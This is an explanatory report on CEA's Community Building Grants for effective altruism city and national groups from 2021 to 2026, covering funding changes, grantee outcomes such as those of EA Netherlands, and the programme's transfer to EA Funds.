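Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups for another seven months. On 22 July 2025 it closed its university programme and passed most of these groups to Kairos, which CEA had set up within its own university team and spun off in August 2024. Open Philanthropy thought organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give, and that Kairos was better placed to provide it.

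Kairos combined funding with mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group would get $500 at first, then more based on a budget its organisers drew up with their mentors' help. Some graduate students could also receive a stipend. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) expected to fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy had and to apply a similar standard. Experienced organisers who did not want a mentor could apply for funding alone.

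CEA paused payments for EA student groups' expenses in June and July 2025 and resumed them on 11 August, giving priority to universities whose semesters began that month, according to CEA's *Group Support Grants are back* (2025). The grants mostly pay for snacks, books and rooms.

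## What became of the city and national groups that stayed in the programme?

When CEA gave up its focus universities in 2022, it kept funding city and national groups, partly because their organisers had become much happier with the programme. According to the CEA Groups Team, Rob Gledhill took over the programme in September 2021 and began by calling 22 of the people it funded to find out how it could serve them better.

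### Closer support from autumn 2021

Over the next six months, Gledhill held about 45 calls a quarter and ran a retreat for organisers after the EA Global conference in London. CEA raised the default grant for a group's expenses to $20,000, double the 2018 figure. It also paid for the equivalent of 8.3 full-time staff and supported hiring in nine places, according to its April 2022 update.

Grantees' net promoter score for the programme rose from +28 to about +65. The score is the percentage who rate the programme 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it 0 to 6. That is a big improvement, but CEA did not say how many people answered, and there can't have been many. If the same 22 people answered both times, about eight of them moving up one band, such as from a 7 or 8 to a 9, would account for the rise. The score also measures only what organisers thought of CEA's help, not whether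 their groups got better at changing people's careers.

The share of highly engaged EAs with a funded organiser in their city was still 36% in early 2022, no higher than in the second quarter of 2021, although CEA had narrowed the programme largely to raise it. CEA was still helping groups to hire in Israel, France, Sweden, New York, Australia, Germany, Washington DC and India, and had already funded an extra organiser in the Czech Republic. Of these places, only Australia was among the seven key locations that had no grant in May 2021, and extra staff for groups that already had an organiser could not raise the percentage. Some of the new posts were also temporary. In Washington, CEA paid for two full-time people, one in a short-term operations job and the other on a 90-day trial.

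CEA published almost nothing at this stage about what the groups achieved, apart from one sentence about an internal analysis. The analysis suggested that EA Israel, one of CEA's strongest city and national groups, had an impact comparable to EA Oxford's, one of its strong university groups. This was striking because Oxford's was one of the four student groups that dominated Open Philanthropy's survey, while Israel was not on CEA's list of key locations. But CEA did not explain how it had measured impact or whether it had allowed for the number of paid staff. Comparing two strong groups also can't show how the average national group compares with the average student group.

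### From 16 eligible places to 11 funded groups

The groups that CEA later funded did not exactly match its 16 key locations of May 2021. *How to join the program* lists the 15 groups that CEA was funding in September 2023, covering 12 countries, two cities and one online community. In March 2026, CEA named 11 groups for that year.

| | Eligible in May 2021 | Funded in September 2023 | Funded in 2026 |
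|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, New York City, Washington DC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Czech Republic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Berlin, Boston, London, Oxford, San Francisco Bay Area | Yes | No | No |
| Israel | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No, but a priority for growth | Yes | Yes, as AI Safety India |
| United Kingdom (national), EA Anywhere (online) | No | Yes | No |

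A place could be eligible without ever getting a grant, so a "No" in 2023 does not mean CEA had removed it from the eligible list. CEA said it chose places for the size of their communities or their promise for growth, the same general reasons it gave in 2021, but it did not explain any individual addition or omission.

London, Oxford and Berlin probably disappeared because CEA was by then paying for national groups in the United Kingdom and Germany. That can't explain why Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area disappeared, because the United States had no national group. Perhaps nobody suitable applied, or the organisers there found money elsewhere. CEA had planned to invest in India since 2021, and Israel's arrival fits CEA's high opinion of the group there. EA Anywhere doesn't fit a policy of choosing places, because it serves people who can't get to a local group.

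Between 2023 and 2026 the programme lost Canada, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and EA Anywhere. CEA did not say whether these groups were denied renewal, stopped applying or found another funder. The Indian grantee's name, AI Safety India, suggests a narrower focus than EA as a whole.

### The closure to new groups

CEA seems to have closed the programme to newcomers at some point between early 2022 and May 2025, without much of an announcement. It was still helping to recruit for India in early 2022. The first dated sign of the closure is a remark in brackets in CEA's *Important announcement for groups* of 9 May 2025, which described CBG as accepting only renewals.

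The only reason CEA gave on its form for expressions of interest was that CBG was "not open for expansion at the moment", which does little to explain the decision. When CEA stopped taking applications in 2020, it kept that form open and named a month when it hoped to resume. This time it also closed the form and gave no date for resuming. Since then, there has been no obvious replacement for a group that leaves, and organisers in new cities have had to apply to EAIF, however large their local community.

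CEA's announcement of May 2025 was mainly about a summer pause in payments. CEA could not pay out any money from 1 June to 31 July while it separated from Effective Ventures, the charity it had belonged to, but it would still review applications and tell people its decisions. Groups that needed money for expenses before August had to apply by 23 May. CEA expected the pause to matter most to student groups whose semesters began around then, in countries such as Australia, Brazil and India. It told CBG grantees that staff would contact them directly, so it is not clear from the announcement whether any organiser's salary was late.

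EAIF was little use as an alternative because EA Funds was also leaving Effective Ventures. Nicole S and calebp (2025) warned in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause* that EA Funds would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. So for two months, a group facing a delay at one funder could not turn to the other.

### What one national group did with its grant

In March 2026 the co-directors of EA Netherlands published part of their latest renewal application (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026, *EA Netherlands*), which describes a funded group in much more detail than CEA's own updates do. They reported that the group spent about €197,000 over the grant period, including €135,000 to pay the two of them for four days' work a week each. They supported about 16 local groups and 750 active members and ran a shared office in Amsterdam, which EAIF helped to fund.

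In 2025, 87 people finished the group's introductory course, up from 36 the year before. Most of the growth came from paid advertising, especially on Instagram. The share of participants who had heard of EA but never engaged with it rose from 41% to 64%, and such people are less likely to have joined anyway. As the course grew, its net promoter score fell from +62 in 2024 to +46 in 2025 and +38 in January 2026, and attendance became less reliable. The group also ran six events meant to reach people outside the movement, but judged that only one had done so.

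The group also paid an outside firm, Bath Social & Development Research, to interview 24 people who had taken part in its activities over the previous three or four years. The interviewers did not know whose work they were evaluating and did not prompt people about particular activities, which made it less likely that either side would steer towards the expected answer. Even so, 18 of the 24 traced a concrete change in their career or education to EA Netherlands. The study had no comparison group of similar people who had never come across EA Netherlands, so it can't show how many would have made the same change anyway. It is still better evidence than an organiser's own estimate.

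This study and CEA's own research on its CBG groups both suggested that newcomers became committed members through belonging to a community, meeting people in person and having a physical place to go. The co-directors concluded that they had been underinvesting in these things and planned to spend more on in-person activities in 2026, including a trial of a face-to-face introductory course. Just over a week later, CEA announced that it was ending most of its personal support for organisers.

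### Why CEA kept the grants and dropped the support

In 2025 CEA reviewed how CBG fitted into its strategy. CEA was growing quickly, from 42 core staff to 66 in a year, and wanted to prepare for much faster growth across the movement from 2027, according to its job advertisement *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund*. It therefore wanted to put its own effort into programmes it could expand. EAGx, its series of regional conferences, had grown well because organisers in many cities could follow the same model. CEA looked into writing a similar playbook for city and national groups, but the best groups did quite different things, so it could not find a common model to copy. A group's impact also depended heavily on its leader, whom a playbook can't supply.

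CEA also concluded that "the large majority" of the programme's impact came through its grants, but published no figures to support this. If that was right, it could stop the retreats, calls and advice, which took a lot of a small team's time, and keep most of the benefit by continuing the grants. The conclusion is plausible, because few people can run a national group full-time without a salary, while many could probably manage without regular calls from CEA. But grantee satisfaction rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 after more calls, a retreat and help with hiring, so organisers clearly valued these things, whether or not they improved the groups.

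A commenter called pete wondered if CEA was biased towards what it could measure. In pete's experience, encouragement and accountability were crucial to a group's success, and the best leaders gave their members both, even though this doesn't scale. Pete expected groups to grow more slowly and get worse over time, but would not call the decision wrong without knowing what else the team would do with its time.

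Good groups may also differ because nobody has properly compared their methods. Erik Jentzen, a community builder at EA Switzerland, one of the 11 grantees, wrote in *Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026) that the field had no agreed strategy. Jentzen thought organisers were always too busy to work out which approach was best and ended up doing "what gets funded". If Jentzen is right, a model worth copying could still be found. CEA thinks a scalable model is possible, particularly for cities, and has considered starting a city group of its own to test one, though not soon.

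Harri Besceli, who ran CBG until 2021, argued in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) that EA had become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth, and that growth-focused community building like CEA's was a big part of the reason. On this view, CEA should first ask whether the movement lives up to its own principles. Besceli was criticising CEA's wider strategy, not the grants, but if Besceli is right, CEA shouldn't prefer a programme because it is easy to expand.

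### What grantees lost and who took over

CEA was fairly open about the drawbacks. Some grantees who had asked for more guidance were now getting less. CEA expected that good organisers would be somewhat harder to recruit and keep, though it did not know by how much, which was an awkward admission given how much it thought depended on a group's leader. Grantees might also lose touch with one another. With less contact between grantees and the people assessing their grants, good ideas might go unfunded and decisions might come as a surprise, which CEA acknowledged had already happened to groups. Jessica McCurdy, who had built UGAP, commented that the change was right for CEA's focus and that "something real is being lost".

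Organisers kept some of the support going themselves by taking over the coordination calls and the programme's Slack chat space. People outside CEA began planning an event to replace the grantees' retreat. A week after the announcement, Jentzen (2026), in *New: EA Community Builder Coordination Channels*, invited community builders to coordinate through two closed Slack channels. CEA's regular check-ins and its work on new resources for CBG groups ended, but grantees could still get help from its community health team when a group ran into trouble.

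The groups' funding was fairly secure. CEA finished, or nearly finished, its 2026 evaluations before the announcement so that the move would not interrupt anyone's funding. It did not expect to raise or lower its standard for grants, and it was raising money for the next few years. EAIF's staff will assess the applications, but Coefficient Giving's money for CBG will stay separate from EAIF's own.

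EA Funds was short of staff when it agreed to take on CBG. Loic Watine, who had recently become director of EA Funds, wrote in spring 2026 that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that part-time managers were not enough. Watine wanted a full-time head for each fund, and noted that the Animal Welfare Fund had gone from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million after getting one. The new head of EAIF was to run CBG as well. CEA first set a deadline of 22 April for applications for the job, then moved it to 3 May, and in the summer was advertising the job with a deadline of 10 August.

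In September 2026, the EA Forum's reference page on the grants still described the transfer to EA Funds as under way and the programme as closed to new applicants, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In March, CEA had said it expected to settle the long-term arrangements, and possibly a new name, by the start of 2027.
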